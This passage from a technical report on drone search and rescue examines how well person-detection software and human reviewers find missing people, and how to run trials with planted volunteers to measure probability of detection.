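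Posture causes similar losses. Most public collections of pictures of people show them upright, and *ForestPersons* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how that affects a detector. The study measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many people a detector finds with how many false alarms it raises, over all thresholds. One detector trained only on standing people scored 60 on standing people and 46 on people lying down. When trained on all postures, it scored 65 or more on each. Season mattered even more. The same detector scored 65 on summer pictures after training on summer pictures, and 6 after training on winter ones.

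Losses from poor light and smoke might belong under "visible" or "flagged", depending on whether the picture still contains the person. Vinaykumar and Kamasani artificially darkened and clouded the HERIDAL test pictures and ran three detectors on them. Recall was between 0.75 and 0.79 in clear conditions and fell to between 0.15 and 0.41 in the heaviest simulated smoke. In darkness equivalent to dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody. At a milder level of darkness, one detector found 45% of the people while another found none in the same pictures, so the people were still in the data and the second detector missed them. The simulated levels do not correspond to measured incidents, so the results are more useful for ranking the dangers than for predicting recall on a particular evening.

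Some newer detectors can lose a person in a way older ones cannot, because the operator types in what to look for. A search team might ask for a person alone, or for a person and the gloves, bag or shoes that might lead to one. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such detector, GLIP, had an average precision for people of 48.6 when the query named only a person and 58.7 when it also named gloves. Another, OWLv2, scored 58.0 either way, because it processes each search term separately. An operator using a detector like GLIP could therefore miss people just by shortening the query.

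### What benchmark recall measures

Benchmark recall estimates a single factor in the product, "flagged", because it counts only the people annotators could see and mark. Suppose 100 people are in the photographed area and trees hide 30 of them. If the annotators mark the other 70 and the software finds 63 of those, its recall is 90%, although it has found only 63 of the 100 people. Recall also leaves out anyone the annotators overlooked, and those people are likely to be hard for the software to find too.

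*Under-Canopy Terrain Reconstruction in Dense Forests Using RGB Imaging* (2026) combines many colour photographs into a picture of the forest floor without its foliage, then looks for people in that picture. In three of the scenes, the reconstruction did not uncover everyone. The published scores explicitly exclude anyone who was not at least partly revealed, following the practice of the dataset's original makers. This is a fair way to test a detector, but a rescue team that reads the result (34 people found, with 18 false alarms) as a POD will overestimate the system's chance of finding someone.

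The solution is to record where people are, whether or not they can be seen. For a motionless volunteer, Venkat and Anjali marked one position per film clip and aligned the images to transfer it to the other frames. This gave every frame a known target, even when the volunteer was half under the canopy. The 7.5% ceiling for a motionless person in earth tones comes from the clips filmed at 60 m and above. In a bright vest, the same volunteer was among the sixteen strongest candidates in up to 95% of frames from 60 m and 100% from 90 m. These tests involved one person at one site, and some groups had as few as five frames. They cannot separate the effects of clothing, height and cover, but they show how much a person's appearance can change the result.

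Recall also depends on whether the detector was trained on images of the same place. In one public release of HERIDAL, Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test images were identical to training images. They removed the duplicates and tested a standard detector only at locations missing from its training. It found 45% of the people at a threshold meant to allow half a false alarm per image, and 53% at a threshold meant to allow one. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's 75 to 79% came from other detectors at other thresholds, so the change of location may explain only part of the gap. But search teams nearly always fly over places that were not in the detector's training images. Lowering recall from 0.9 to 0.45 in the worked example reduces the POD from 54% to 27%.

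### HERIDAL, SARD and WiSARD

Most published recall figures for wilderness search come from three image datasets. HERIDAL contains about 1,600 overhead photographs of wilderness. According to *Real-Time Search and Rescue with Drones* (Ciccone and Ceruti, 2025), they were taken from a height of 40 to 65 m, and each contains at least one person. SARD consists of 1,981 frames from drone video, shot from lower down and at an angle, in which actors play lost or injured people. WiSARD is the largest, with 33,786 colour and 22,156 thermal images from 12 places in Washington State, taken from 20 to 120 m above volunteers who sat, lay, walked and waved.

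On WiSARD, Broyles and colleagues' own detectors reached a recall of 0.845 in colour and 0.959 in thermal. Before training and testing the colour detector, they cut the images into tiles and discarded almost every tile without a person. In a real search nearly every tile is empty, so the colour detector's low false alarm rate on WiSARD is a poor guide to how many false alarms a reviewer would face.

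The people in the pictures are also unrealistic. Manzini and Murphy point out that they often wear bright, clean clothes, while searchers often find missing people covered in mud and dirt. Many stand in the open or on a trail, and some hold the drone's controller, whereas lost people tend to seek shelter and move downhill. A detector trained on such pictures may learn to rely on the volunteers' clothing to find people.

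The criticism fits WiSARD less well than the other two. Its volunteers changed clothes during the flights, and about 41,000 of its pictures show people off the trail. But like HERIDAL and SARD, it has no labels for how much of each person is hidden. This weakness matters most for the product of stages, because without those labels nobody can use the three datasets to calculate how recall falls as cover thickens.

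### Newer datasets that record cover

ForestPersons has labels for how visible each person is. Kim and colleagues filmed volunteers standing, sitting and lying in woodland from 1.5 to 2 m above the ground, the height at which a small drone might fly beneath the canopy. The dataset contains 96,482 images with 204,078 marked people. Annotators graded each person's visibility at one of four levels, from 20 (almost unrecognisable) to 100 (nothing in the way). The detectors they tested scored better as more of the person showed, a relation that cannot be measured with the older datasets.

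The older datasets also prepare a detector badly for these woods. Kim and colleagues trained the same type of detector on each dataset and tested it on its home pictures and on ForestPersons, counting a find when the detector's box matched the person's at least roughly:

| Training pictures | Average precision at home | Average precision on ForestPersons |
|---|---|---|
| SARD | 90.8 | 7.8 |
| HERIDAL | 70.8 | 0.3 |
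| WiSARD | 51.7 | 29.0 |

The dataset with the highest score on its own test data did not transfer best. Much of the sharp drop in scores comes from the change in viewpoint from high above to head height, so the table does not isolate the effect of cover.

Even ForestPersons has no boxes for people who are entirely hidden, because its annotators boxed only the visible parts of people. In each of its three splits, 57 to 63% of the labelled people are fully in view. A planner can use it to estimate "flagged" for different degrees of cover, but not "visible".

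The Weitefeld pictures come from a real search. Amala Arokia Nathan and colleagues published them with 34,424 labels, which track 405 objects through successive photographs as trees hide and reveal them. Six standard methods for picking out unusual objects all performed poorly, especially where vegetation covered much of the object. The objects are barrels, tarpaulins, huts and the occasional passer-by, and each is in the dataset because a volunteer noticed it. A detector with perfect recall on these labels would find everything the volunteers noticed, but how much they missed is unknown.

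ForestPersons has a companion dataset, ForestBelongings, with 31,897 pictures of clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags left on the forest floor. Searchers often find such things before they find the person. Manzini and Murphy criticize earlier datasets for either leaving belongings out or deliberately including them as examples of false alarms, which trains the software to ignore evidence a search team would want.

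### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

For one search, researchers published both their detector's benchmark recall and what happened when they used it. Patricia Wu-Murad, 60, disappeared on 10 April 2023 while hiking alone on the Kumano Kodo trails in Nara Prefecture, Japan. Police officers, helicopters and dogs searched for three days. The authorities considered drones but decided that the dense canopy made success unlikely.

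Her family then hired private teams from the United States, whose drone crews took 128 photographs and 243 videos (98.9 GB) between 23 April and 15 May. The family also asked the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue for help. Manzini and Murphy, who work with the centre, extracted two frames from each second of video, for a total of 18,759 images, and applied two methods.

The RX spectral classifier needs no training. It marks pixels whose colour is statistically unusual for the image. Almost every image has some, so Manzini and Murphy kept only images with one to four sizeable clusters of marked pixels. They inspected all 5,234 of these images and passed none to the search teams.

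The other was an EfficientDet neural network, which they had trained on HERIDAL. It drew boxes in 1,377 images, and they inspected those and sent four to the search teams. None of the four appears to show a person, but each contains something odd that nobody could immediately explain.

On HERIDAL's test pictures, the same network had a recall of 91.4%, about as good as the best published results, or 84.0% under another common rule for deciding when a box counts as a find. Both figures use an alert threshold of 0.5. The team used a stricter threshold of 0.6 to get the count of 1,377 images, so the detector's recall on HERIDAL at that setting could not have been higher than these figures.

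In the Japanese pictures it regularly overlooked members of the search team and drew boxes around bushes, rocks and branches. Manzini and Murphy do not report how many searchers appeared and how many the network missed, so the search yields no field recall. (Searchers in the pictures can serve as a deliberate test if somebody counts them.)

The search could have missed Wu-Murad at every stage. Surviving flight position data suggest that the drones did not cover the whole area, though Murphy and Manzini say nobody can confirm this. Much of the ground was cliff. Dense canopy hid the forest floor from above, so some crews flew below the treetops with the camera at a slant. As a result, the software, which had been trained on overhead photographs, received images with a mixture of heights, angles and resolutions. Murphy and Manzini expected Wu-Murad to be injured and covered in dirt and leaves.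 They contrast this with the Polish rescue at Cergowa, where the missing man was on his feet and in the open.

In September 2024 a fisherman found her backpack and one shoe near a stream. The stream was on a different trail from the one her family first thought she had taken, according to CBS News' *Connecticut woman's remains found over 2 years after she went missing* (2025). Japanese officials searched there again and found nothing more. On 27 April 2025 a member of the original search team found human remains and more of her belongings in the same area, in the village of Totsukawa (Northwest Asian Weekly, 2025). A DNA test confirmed in May that the remains were hers.

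Neither news report connects the place with the drone pictures. If the crews concentrated on the trail she was thought to have taken, the probability of area assigned to it was too high, and even a perfect detector would have found nothing there. The network's failure to recognise searchers is firm evidence that it was weak on this terrain, but it is not evidence that it missed her.

### The reviewer's own misses

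Reviewers miss people too, and where their misses enter the calculation depends on whether they check only the software's alerts or every picture. The studies of drone crews contain more about how crews look than about how often they miss someone. Murphy and Manzini report that people who inspect search photographs are often tired from the search itself and may not examine the whole picture, but they give no miss rate for this. Nilsen cites a 2020 study by Vollan, Nyås and Saunderson that tracked drone pilots' eyes during searches. Untrained pilots looked mostly at the upper centre of the screen and neglected the sides and the bottom. With the camera tilted as Nilsen recommends, the bottom of the screen shows the steepest view, which is the most likely to reveal somebody behind a boulder, so pilots who neglect it lose part of the tilt's benefit.

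Missing people are also extremely rare in the material. Even in the successful search at Cergowa, at most three of the 81 hits from the four flights showed the man. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for target objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one. When one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30% and gave up on each picture sooner. With the same miss rates, "accepted" in the worked example would fall from 0.93 to 0.70, and the POD from 56% to 42%.

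The effect may be smaller in rescue work. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that most of the extra misses vanished when volunteers could correct a hasty answer, which suggests that they had responded too quickly. In later experiments with harder pictures, being able to correct an answer did not always help. A rescue reviewer also knows that a life may depend on the answer, and judging a small cut-out around an alert is easier than searching a whole photograph. The 30% figure is therefore more relevant to crews who scan full pictures than to those who only check alerts, but these experiments did not measure either group's miss rate.

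A reviewer who looks through every picture gives the system a second chance, because a person the software has missed may still catch the reviewer's eye. How much that is worth depends on whether the reviewer looks just as hard where the software has raised no alert. Suppose the reviewer would find 60% of the people the software misses when looking carefully, and 20% when trusting the software. With the other chances as before, the POD would be:

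| What the reviewer does | Software recall 0.90 | Software recall 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks alerts only | 54% | 27% |
| Also searches the other pictures, trusting the software | 55% | 34% |
| Also searches the other pictures carefully | 58% | 49% |

With good software, misplaced trust costs three points. With the recall that Venkat and Anjali measured at unfamiliar locations, it costs fifteen.

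Experiments outside search and rescue suggest that people do relax in this way. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that prompted them about most events. When the aid failed to prompt, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid on the same events.

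Reading medical images is closer to a rescue reviewer's work. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 readers 60 sets of breast X-rays with the output of detection software, and 19 other readers the same sets without it. The readers with the software caught fewer cancers on average, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark. The study purposely included many cases in which the software was wrong, so it shows what happens when the software fails, not whether it helps overall.

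The organisers at Weitefeld tried to prevent this kind of reliance. They gave volunteers automatic masks that highlighted unusual colours, but warned them that the masks could miss relevant areas and that they should not rely on them alone. They did not test whether the warning worked. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest a warning tied to flight conditions. A drone can measure ambient light, so the system could alert the reviewer when it is too dark for the detector. The reviewer would then know that an empty screen is not evidence that nobody is there, and that somebody has to look at the pictures or send a thermal camera.

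## How to run a trial with planted targets

Until 1978 the U.S. Coast Guard was in much the same position as a rescue team that logs its finds and knows nothing about its misses. Its sweep width tables dated from the Second World War and had been updated only once, using sighting reports from ships and aircraft on ordinary missions and exercises. Edwards, Mazour and colleagues (1980) point out in *Analysis of Visual Detection Performance for 16-Foot Boat and Life Raft Targets* that this update had no information about the targets crews missed.

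The Coast Guard put out the targets itself so that it could count every miss. A planted target is a volunteer, mannequin or object that staff place at a recorded position. A detection opportunity is one occasion on which a searcher or sensor passes a target and could have detected it. The first experiment, in Block Island Sound off Rhode Island in September and October 1978, produced 695 detection opportunities (Edwards, Mazour and colleagues, *Analysis of Visual Detection Performance (Fall 1978 Experiment)*). Three more experiments had raised the total to 2,234 by October 1979.

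### Choosing the ground and placing the targets

Robe and Frost (2002), in *A Method for Determining Effective Sweep Widths for Land Searches*, adapted the sea procedure for volunteer teams on foot. Potomac Management Group's *A Simple Guide to Conducting Ground Search and Rescue Detection Experiments* (2006) turned it into a manual with a spreadsheet that does the arithmetic. Both advise choosing terrain similar to what the team usually searches, with one type of vegetation throughout, and using only a few types of target. A trial that varies everything at once has too few detection opportunities of each kind.

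The staff first measure roughly how far away a searcher can see the target. They walk away from it until it disappears, approach from another direction until it comes into view, and average eight such distances. They then space the targets about three times this average apart along the route, so that a searcher's report can match only one of them. They place each target at a random distance to either side of the route, up to one and a half times the average.

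Staff use random numbers to choose each target's position, because people who choose places by eye tend to pick ones that suit the trial. They put the target at the chosen point whether or not they think anyone can see it from the route, and they do nothing to make it easier or harder to see. Potomac Management Group adds that staff should press down the undergrowth beneath a dummy, because a real body is heavier and would sink into it.

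Sometimes the chosen point can't be seen from anywhere on the route. The 2006 guide tells staff to record it as a "virtual" target, with its lateral range, and to move the dummy closer until someone on the route can see it. Suppose 8 of 40 random points lie behind a ridge and searchers find 16 of the other 32 targets. Leaving out the hidden points gives a detection rate of 50%, but counting them as misses gives 40%, which is the rate for the actual terrain.

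Some targets also have to be far enough from the route that searchers rarely find them. In Robe and Frost's experiment near Logan, West Virginia, the staff underestimated how far away searchers could see a black rubbish bag stuffed with balloons, and placed no bag more than 37 m from the route. Searchers reported about half the bags at that distance, so the data were barely enough to calculate a sweep width. Robe and Frost advise placing targets farther out if searchers find the most distant ones more than 10% of the time.

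### Keeping the searchers in the dark

The land guides vary the number of targets between 10 and 40 and keep it secret until the last searcher has finished, because a searcher who knows there are ten will stop looking after the tenth or search harder after the ninth. Staff walk well past each target's position before leaving the route, then double back to place it, so that trampled grass does not give it away. Searchers set out one at a time, each followed by a recorder who gives no hints. If a searcher is unsure about a sighting, the recorder may ask whether it would be worth investigating on a real search, and counts it as a report only if the answer is yes.

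*Evaluation of Night Vision Goggles (NVG) for Maritime Search and Rescue* (Gross, Wallace and colleagues, 1999) describes Coast Guard trials in which helicopter crews searched at night for small boats, life rafts and shop mannequins in life jackets. The crews knew which type of target was out each night, but not the targets' locations or exact number. They stayed on their planned flight lines instead of turning off to check sightings, and an observer on board recorded the time, direction and estimated distance of each report.

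A trial should also resemble an ordinary shift. Edwards and colleagues aimed for about six detection opportunities an hour, to collect data quickly without overloading the lookouts. They also found that performance declined with time. They estimated that a cutter's crew had a 94% chance of detecting a small white boat one nautical mile from the track at the start of a search, and an 87% chance after six hours. In the helicopter trials, three searchers achieved only about 80% of the sweep width of the usual four. A drone team that tests its system with its best pilot and a fresh reviewer will get a higher detection rate than its ordinary crew can achieve when tired.

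### Scoring and fitting the curve

Each opportunity receives a 1 for a detection or a 0 for a miss. A report counts as a detection only if its time, direction and distance agree with a target's recorded position. The staff recheck the targets' positions at the end of the day. In the Coast Guard experiments, staff excluded any boat that had drifted from its anchorage, because they could no longer tell how far away the searchers had passed.

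The scorers also need a maximum distance beyond which passing a target no longer counts as an opportunity. The Coast Guard set it at one and a half times the greatest lateral range at which crews had detected anything under comparable conditions. The helicopter crews made 682 detections in 1,651 opportunities, or 41%, but this percentage depends on the limit and is not their recall. A longer limit would have added distant misses and lowered the percentage, but it would hardly have changed the sweep width, because the lateral range curve is close to zero at those distances.

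On land, analysts can get the sweep width W simply by adding up misses and finds. For the sea trials, analysts fitted a logistic curve to the ones and zeros:

p(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − bx))

Here x is the lateral range, *a* sets the chance of detection close to the track, and *b* sets how quickly it falls with distance. A statistics program finds the values that make the observed finds and misses most likely. The area under both sides of the curve is then

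W = (2 ÷ b) × ln(1 + e^a)

Suppose a trial gives a = 2.2 and b = 0.1 per metre. The detection chance is then 90% at the track and 31% at 30 m, and W is 46 m. For a camera pointing straight down, W must include only the ground inside the picture. If the picture ends 30 m to either side of the track, W is 39 m.

Adding terms for wind, light or clothing to the equation lets one set of trials yield sweep widths for several conditions. Edwards and colleagues estimated that the Coast Guard's 41- and 44-foot boats had a sweep width of 4.7 nautical miles when searching for a white 16-foot boat in a light wind under clear skies. In a 20-knot wind, with full cloud and a 4-foot swell, the sweep width was 0.4 nautical miles. Their trials included very little worse weather, because the staff would have cancelled them for safety. Drone trials have the same limit, so their results should not be extended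 to sleet or high wind.

W needs an error range too. In an example with typical errors, Gross and colleagues calculated a W of 1.15 nautical miles with a 90% interval from 0.61 to 1.84. If a search has a coverage of 1 at the central value, the random search formula gives a probability of detection (POD) of 63%. At the ends of the interval, the POD is 41% and 80%.

### Changes for a drone and its software

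Potomac Management Group's second volume (2006) adapts the land method for searchers on horses and vehicles, but says aircraft need more extensive changes and refers readers to the designers. The Coast Guard's helicopter trials are a closer model for drones. In those trials, targets lie scattered over an area, the aircraft flies parallel lines across it, and analysts use the position log to work out which targets each line passed.

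The staff should fix and record the software version, the alert threshold, the flying height and speed, and any search words the operator types in before anyone sees a result. If the developer can choose the threshold afterwards, the choice will favour the value that happened to work best on those particular people, and the reported recall will be too high. The staff should also save every box the software scored, including those below the threshold, so that analysts can study other settings later, but the main result should come from the setting chosen in advance.

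The team should run the trial somewhere that does not appear in the detector's training pictures, so it should ask the supplier where those were taken. When Venkat and Anjali tested a detector at locations missing from its training, it found only about half the people. The team's own practice field is unsuitable if the supplier has ever received pictures of it.

A trial should vary the volunteers' posture and clothing, as well as the cover and temperature, because all four affect detection. Three postures, three kinds of clothing, three levels of cover and two temperatures make 54 combinations, so a trial with 60 volunteers has about one person for each. That is too few to measure recall for every combination, but the trial can still estimate the effect of each factor if the staff assign the factors at random.

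Without random assignment, two factors can vary together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Gross and colleagues give the example of a trial in which the moonlit nights happen to be the windy ones. Moonlight helps the crew and wind hinders them, so the data may show no effect from either. The same problem would arise in a drone trial if the volunteers in dark clothes all arrived early, while the ground was cold and a thermal camera worked best. Edwards and colleagues alternated the order of fast and slow searches between crews to guard against this. For light and weather, which nobody can assign, Potomac Management Group recommends running the same experiment twice, first in good conditions and then in the conditions of interest.

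**Some segments should contain no targets.** These segments show how many false alarms the software raises and how long a reviewer takes to clear them. They also keep the reviewer from assuming that every flight contains a target. If the software raises no false alarms over 5 km² of empty ground, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate on such ground is below about 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 per km².

**A trial should measure recall by person as well as by image.** Suppose five volunteers in a meadow appear in 12 photographs each, and the software flags them in all 60. Another five, under trees, are visible in two photographs each, and the software misses them in all 10. Recall by image is 60 out of 70, or 86%, but recall by person is 5 out of 10, or 50%. Recall by person can also be higher than recall by image, because someone who appears in six overlapping photographs counts as found if the software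 flags them in just one.

The scorers also have to decide in advance how close an alert must be to a volunteer's recorded position to count as a find. Suppose the software scatters 30 false alarms at random over 10 hectares. The chance that at least one falls within 10 m of a given volunteer is about 9%, so the software would sometimes get credit for a person it had not detected. With a limit of 5 m the chance is about 2%, but the limit cannot be smaller than the error in the recorded positions. Checking whether the box in the image contains the volunteer removes most of the doubt.

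### Volunteers, mannequins and rubble

The best stand-in for a victim depends on the sensor. A trial of dogs that follow airborne scent needs living people as targets, as Potomac Management Group notes. For searchers on foot, the group's dummies are made of disposable coveralls, with a cardboard tube for a leg and boxes for the chest. Koester and colleagues based the design on records of real incidents and put the cost at one to four dollars each. The dummies are about the right size and colour, which is probably enough for a human eye at 30 m. A neural network trained on people may not detect them, and the trial would then underestimate the software's recall.

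*Volunteers* look realistic in colour images. They can lie face down, curl up or sit against a tree in muddy brown clothes. But they need warmth, food and a way to call for help, so they can't lie still in freezing rain until morning. They may fidget or look up at the drone. They also look too warm in thermal images if they have just walked from a warm car, because the surface of their clothing takes time to cool. Having them lie in place for a while before the first flight can reduce this error.

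*Heated mannequins* can stay out all night without moving. An adult at rest gives off about 100 watts, so a mannequin with a similar output needs a heavy battery or frequent visits. It also needs realistic surface temperatures, because a thermal camera records those rather than total heat. A person's face may be much warmer than a sleeve or a wet trouser leg, but a simple heater warms the whole figure evenly and makes it too conspicuous. An unheated mannequin is not conspicuous enough, although it may be a fair substitute for somebody who has died and cooled. Staff can check a mannequin by putting it beside a volunteer who has been lying outside for an hour and comparing the two in the thermal image.

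*Simulated rubble*, such as the piles of broken concrete that rescue teams train on, lets volunteers lie partly buried without the danger of a real collapse. For an aerial camera, the useful positions are on the surface or in gaps open to the sky. Dust matters a lot there because it turns skin, clothes and concrete the same grey. Training piles also tend to lack the bedding, curtains and clothes that spill out of a collapsed home, so a trial on clean concrete will probably produce too few false alarms. Teams use the same piles for years, so pictures of them are likely to be in training data.

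A trial can use both volunteers and mannequins, but staff should place some of each in similar positions to compare detection rates. If the software finds 18 of 20 volunteers and 9 of 20 mannequins, the mannequins are poor substitutes, and staff should not combine the two groups' results.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial in which the software misses nobody does not show that its miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding n people in a row is (1 − m)^n. The upper 95% bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%. For all but very small trials, it is close to

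3 ÷ n

If a trial finds all n planted targets, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 3/n, where the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. After 10 finds without a miss, the miss rate could still be about 26% (the shortcut gives 30%). After 30, the bound is about 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 finds in a row, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

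Each miss raises the number of people needed:

| Misses in the trial | People needed to show a miss rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

The staff must choose the size of the trial before it starts. If they add volunteers after each miss until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. They should also plan for the possibility that software that meets the standard fails the trial by chance. Software that misses 3 people in 100 meets the 5% standard but has only a 17% chance of finding 59 people in a row. Software that misses 1 in 100 has a 55% chance.

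Most trials include some misses, and then the result needs an interval. In forest trials, one automatic drone system found 38 of 42 people, or 90.5%. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 77% to 97%. Recalls outside that range fit the result poorly, because at a true recall of 77% the chance of finding 38 or more of the 42 people is about 2.5%, and at 97% the chance of finding 38 or fewer is also about 2.5%.

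A common shortcut for the 95% confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 38 out of 42 it gives 82% to 99%, and the lower end is too high. For 42 out of 42 it gives 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies there is no uncertainty.

The width of the interval can change a planner's decision. Suppose a segment has a probability of area of 0.60, and a search that found nothing had a POD between 77% and 97%. The probability left in the segment is 0.14 if the POD was 77% and 0.02 if it was 97%. At 0.14 the segment may still be worth another flight, but at 0.02 it almost certainly isn't.

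### Repeated passes over the same volunteer

All these calculations are valid only if the opportunities are independent of each other. Flying over 20 volunteers five times does not provide 100 independent opportunities, because if the software misses a volunteer under a spruce on the first pass, it will probably miss the same volunteer on the fifth.

The Logan experiment shows how much a target's position can affect the result. Thirty-two searchers each passed the same 12 orange gloves. They reported the two gloves 14 m from the route 34 times out of 64, and a glove at 17 m 29 times out of 32. Another glove, 41 m from the route, lay on an open, sunlit slope across a ravine, and 25 of the 32 searchers saw it. Without those 25 finds, the estimate of W drops from 36 m to 33 m. One glove could change the estimate this much because the 384 chances to spot a glove came from only 12 positions.

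The problem is probably worse for software, because 32 searchers each look in their own way, while a fixed version of a detector normally returns the same output for the same picture. Another pass adds information only to the extent that the light, the angle or the volunteer has changed.

Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if passes over the same person are no more alike than passes over different people, and 1 if the software finds each person either every time or never. With k passes per person, the number of opportunities has to be divided by the design effect:

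1 + (k − 1) × ρ

For 20 volunteers and five passes each, that gives:

| ρ | Design effect | Independent opportunities the 100 passes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 33 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 20 |

Suppose the software succeeds on 90 of the 100 passes. If the passes were independent, the exact interval would be 82% to 95%. If ρ is 0.5, the result is equivalent to about 30 finds in 33 independent passes, and the interval widens to 76% to 98%. If all ten misses came from two volunteers whom the software never found, the result is equivalent to finding 18 people out of 20, and the interval is 68% to 99%.

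Extra passes over the same volunteers soon add little information. With ρ at 0.5, an unlimited number of flights over 20 volunteers gives no more information than 40 independent detection opportunities. Flying once over 100 people is far more informative, and having the same volunteers move to new random positions between flights is an easy compromise.

The simplest correction is to give each volunteer one result per complete search, found or missed, and to calculate the interval from the number of volunteers. This discards some information but doesn't overstate the amount of data. To use every pass, an analyst can run a cluster bootstrap. A program draws 20 volunteers at random from the 20, allowing repeats, keeps all the passes for each one drawn, and recalculates recall. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the recall values form the interval. The method is unreliable with only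 a handful of volunteers and useless when there were no misses, because every draw then gives 100%.

Targets at the same site or on the same day also form a cluster. Sixty volunteers on one hillside on one cloudy morning share the same trees and light, so the trial may give a precise result for that hillside that is of little use in the next valley. Robe and Frost recommend 250 to 500 detection opportunities for each type of target, and several experiments under similar conditions before anyone relies on the result. A drone team with 60 volunteers would learn more by putting 15 at each of four sites.

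### Whether volunteers are too easy to find

The most serious doubt about planted targets is that they may be easier to see than people who are actually lost. Volunteers are healthy, and they go where staff tell them to, in places where staff can safely retrieve them. A lost person who has crawled under a fallen tree to get out of the wind may be much harder to see. A trial that leaves out such cases will misestimate the detection rate for lost people, however many targets it uses.

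A trial with motionless volunteers may instead underestimate the chance of finding a walker who waves at the drone. Robe and Frost point out that their targets never move or answer, so the sweep width for somebody who wants to be found will normally be larger. A trial is still likely to overestimate the chance of finding people who are unconscious, frightened or well hidden.

Careful trial design can remove some of that excess. Assigning volunteers random positions keeps them from picking comfortable clearings, and virtual targets can represent people in places too dangerous for volunteers. The staff can dress volunteers in dull, dirty clothes and use records of past searches to decide how many to place under trees, beside streams or against walls.

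If the mix of open ground and tree cover in a trial differs from that in real searches, the team can reweight the results afterwards. Suppose half the volunteers lay in the open, where the software found 95%, and half lay under trees, where it found 50%. The trial's overall recall is 72.5%. If 80% of missing people in that district end up under trees, the expected recall is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%. The 80% figure may be too low because it comes from people whom searchers eventually found, and those who were never found may have been in thicker cover.

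For this reason, the result for each kind of target is more useful than the average. A planner looking for a man with dementia in a brown coat should use the result for motionless volunteers in dull clothes under similar cover, even if only 15 of them took part and the interval is wide. If the software found 9 of those 15, the exact interval is 32% to 84%, and 32% is a sensible value to plan with until a larger trial narrows the interval.

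## What trials of drone and helicopter crews found

Search crews can already find people without detection software. Pilots and camera operators watch the screen, and some helicopters also carry observers at the windows. The baseline is therefore the crew's probability of detection (POD) without the software, and the software is useful if it raises the POD of the whole team.

A trial has to compare crews with and without the software on similar targets, because the software's recall alone does not show how many more people a team will find. Suppose a trained crew finds 73 of 100 people under dense trees, and software running on the same video finds 60. If the crew also found all 60, the team still finds 73. If the software finds 60% of the 27 people the crew missed, it adds about 16 and the team finds about 89. The team may find fewer than 73 if the crew watches the screen less closely because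 the software is running.

The baseline also depends on how well the crew flies. Nilsen reports that drones seldom found the missing person during the Norwegian police's trial period, which began in 2019. Finds rose markedly in the first year of the national service, after the police had added standard search patterns to the pilots' training. More flights would also have produced more finds, so the rise is weak evidence that the training helped. A trial with planted targets avoids that problem.

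### SAVIOUR 2024

Nilsen, Størdal and colleagues (2026) report a trial called SAVIOUR 2024 in *Beyond Platform Type*. From 16 to 18 October 2024, six helicopter crews and six drone teams from Norwegian rescue organisations searched three sectors in the hills of Gjesdal, in south-west Norway. The organisers made sectors with denser vegetation smaller, so that each would take about as long to search and tiredness would not distort the comparison.

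Forty-five volunteers served as targets and kept still at recorded positions. Each wore a T-shirt and hat in a unique combination of colours over ordinary layers for the season, so that a crew could report by radio which person it had found. The crews did not know exactly how many volunteers there were, and staff moved the volunteers before the same crew searched a sector again. The researchers then checked the reported finds against the recorded positions and the video.

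The crews made 48 search flights, or sorties. For each one, Nilsen and colleagues calculated the POD as the share of the volunteers in the sector that the crew found. The averages were:

| Sector | Area | Volunteers per sortie | Helicopters | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open pasture with shrubs | 0.61 km² | 6 | 83% (6 sorties) | 93% (5 sorties) |
| Mixed deciduous woodland | 0.22 km² | 5 | 94% (7 sorties) | 96% (11 sorties) |
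| Dense spruce, closed canopy | 0.11 km² | 5 | 71% (7 sorties) | 73% (12 sorties) |
| All sectors | | | 83% (20 sorties) | 86% (28 sorties) |

Multiplying volunteers by sorties gives 251 detection opportunities, and the averages imply that crews made about 213 of these detections. Crews found at least one volunteer on every sortie and all of them on 26 of the 48.

After allowing for vegetation, the probability of detection (POD) was about 4 points lower for helicopters than for drones, but the 95% interval runs from 15 points lower to 8 points higher, so the trial can't rule out a sizeable advantage for drones. Vegetation mattered more. POD in the spruce was 16 points lower than in the pasture and 23 points lower than in the mixed woodland.

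The thermal camera may matter too. Five of the helicopter crews had one, and four of those crews also had five observers. The air ambulance crew searched by eye alone on its four sorties, and its POD was 22 to 24 points lower than that of the other methods. No other crew searched this way, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the crew.

#### The spread in the spruce forest

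POD over the spruce varied widely between sorties, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points for helicopters and 26 for drones. With only five volunteers per sortie, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 20 points, even if every volunteer were equally easy to find on every sortie. The rest of the variation probably comes from something that differed between sorties.

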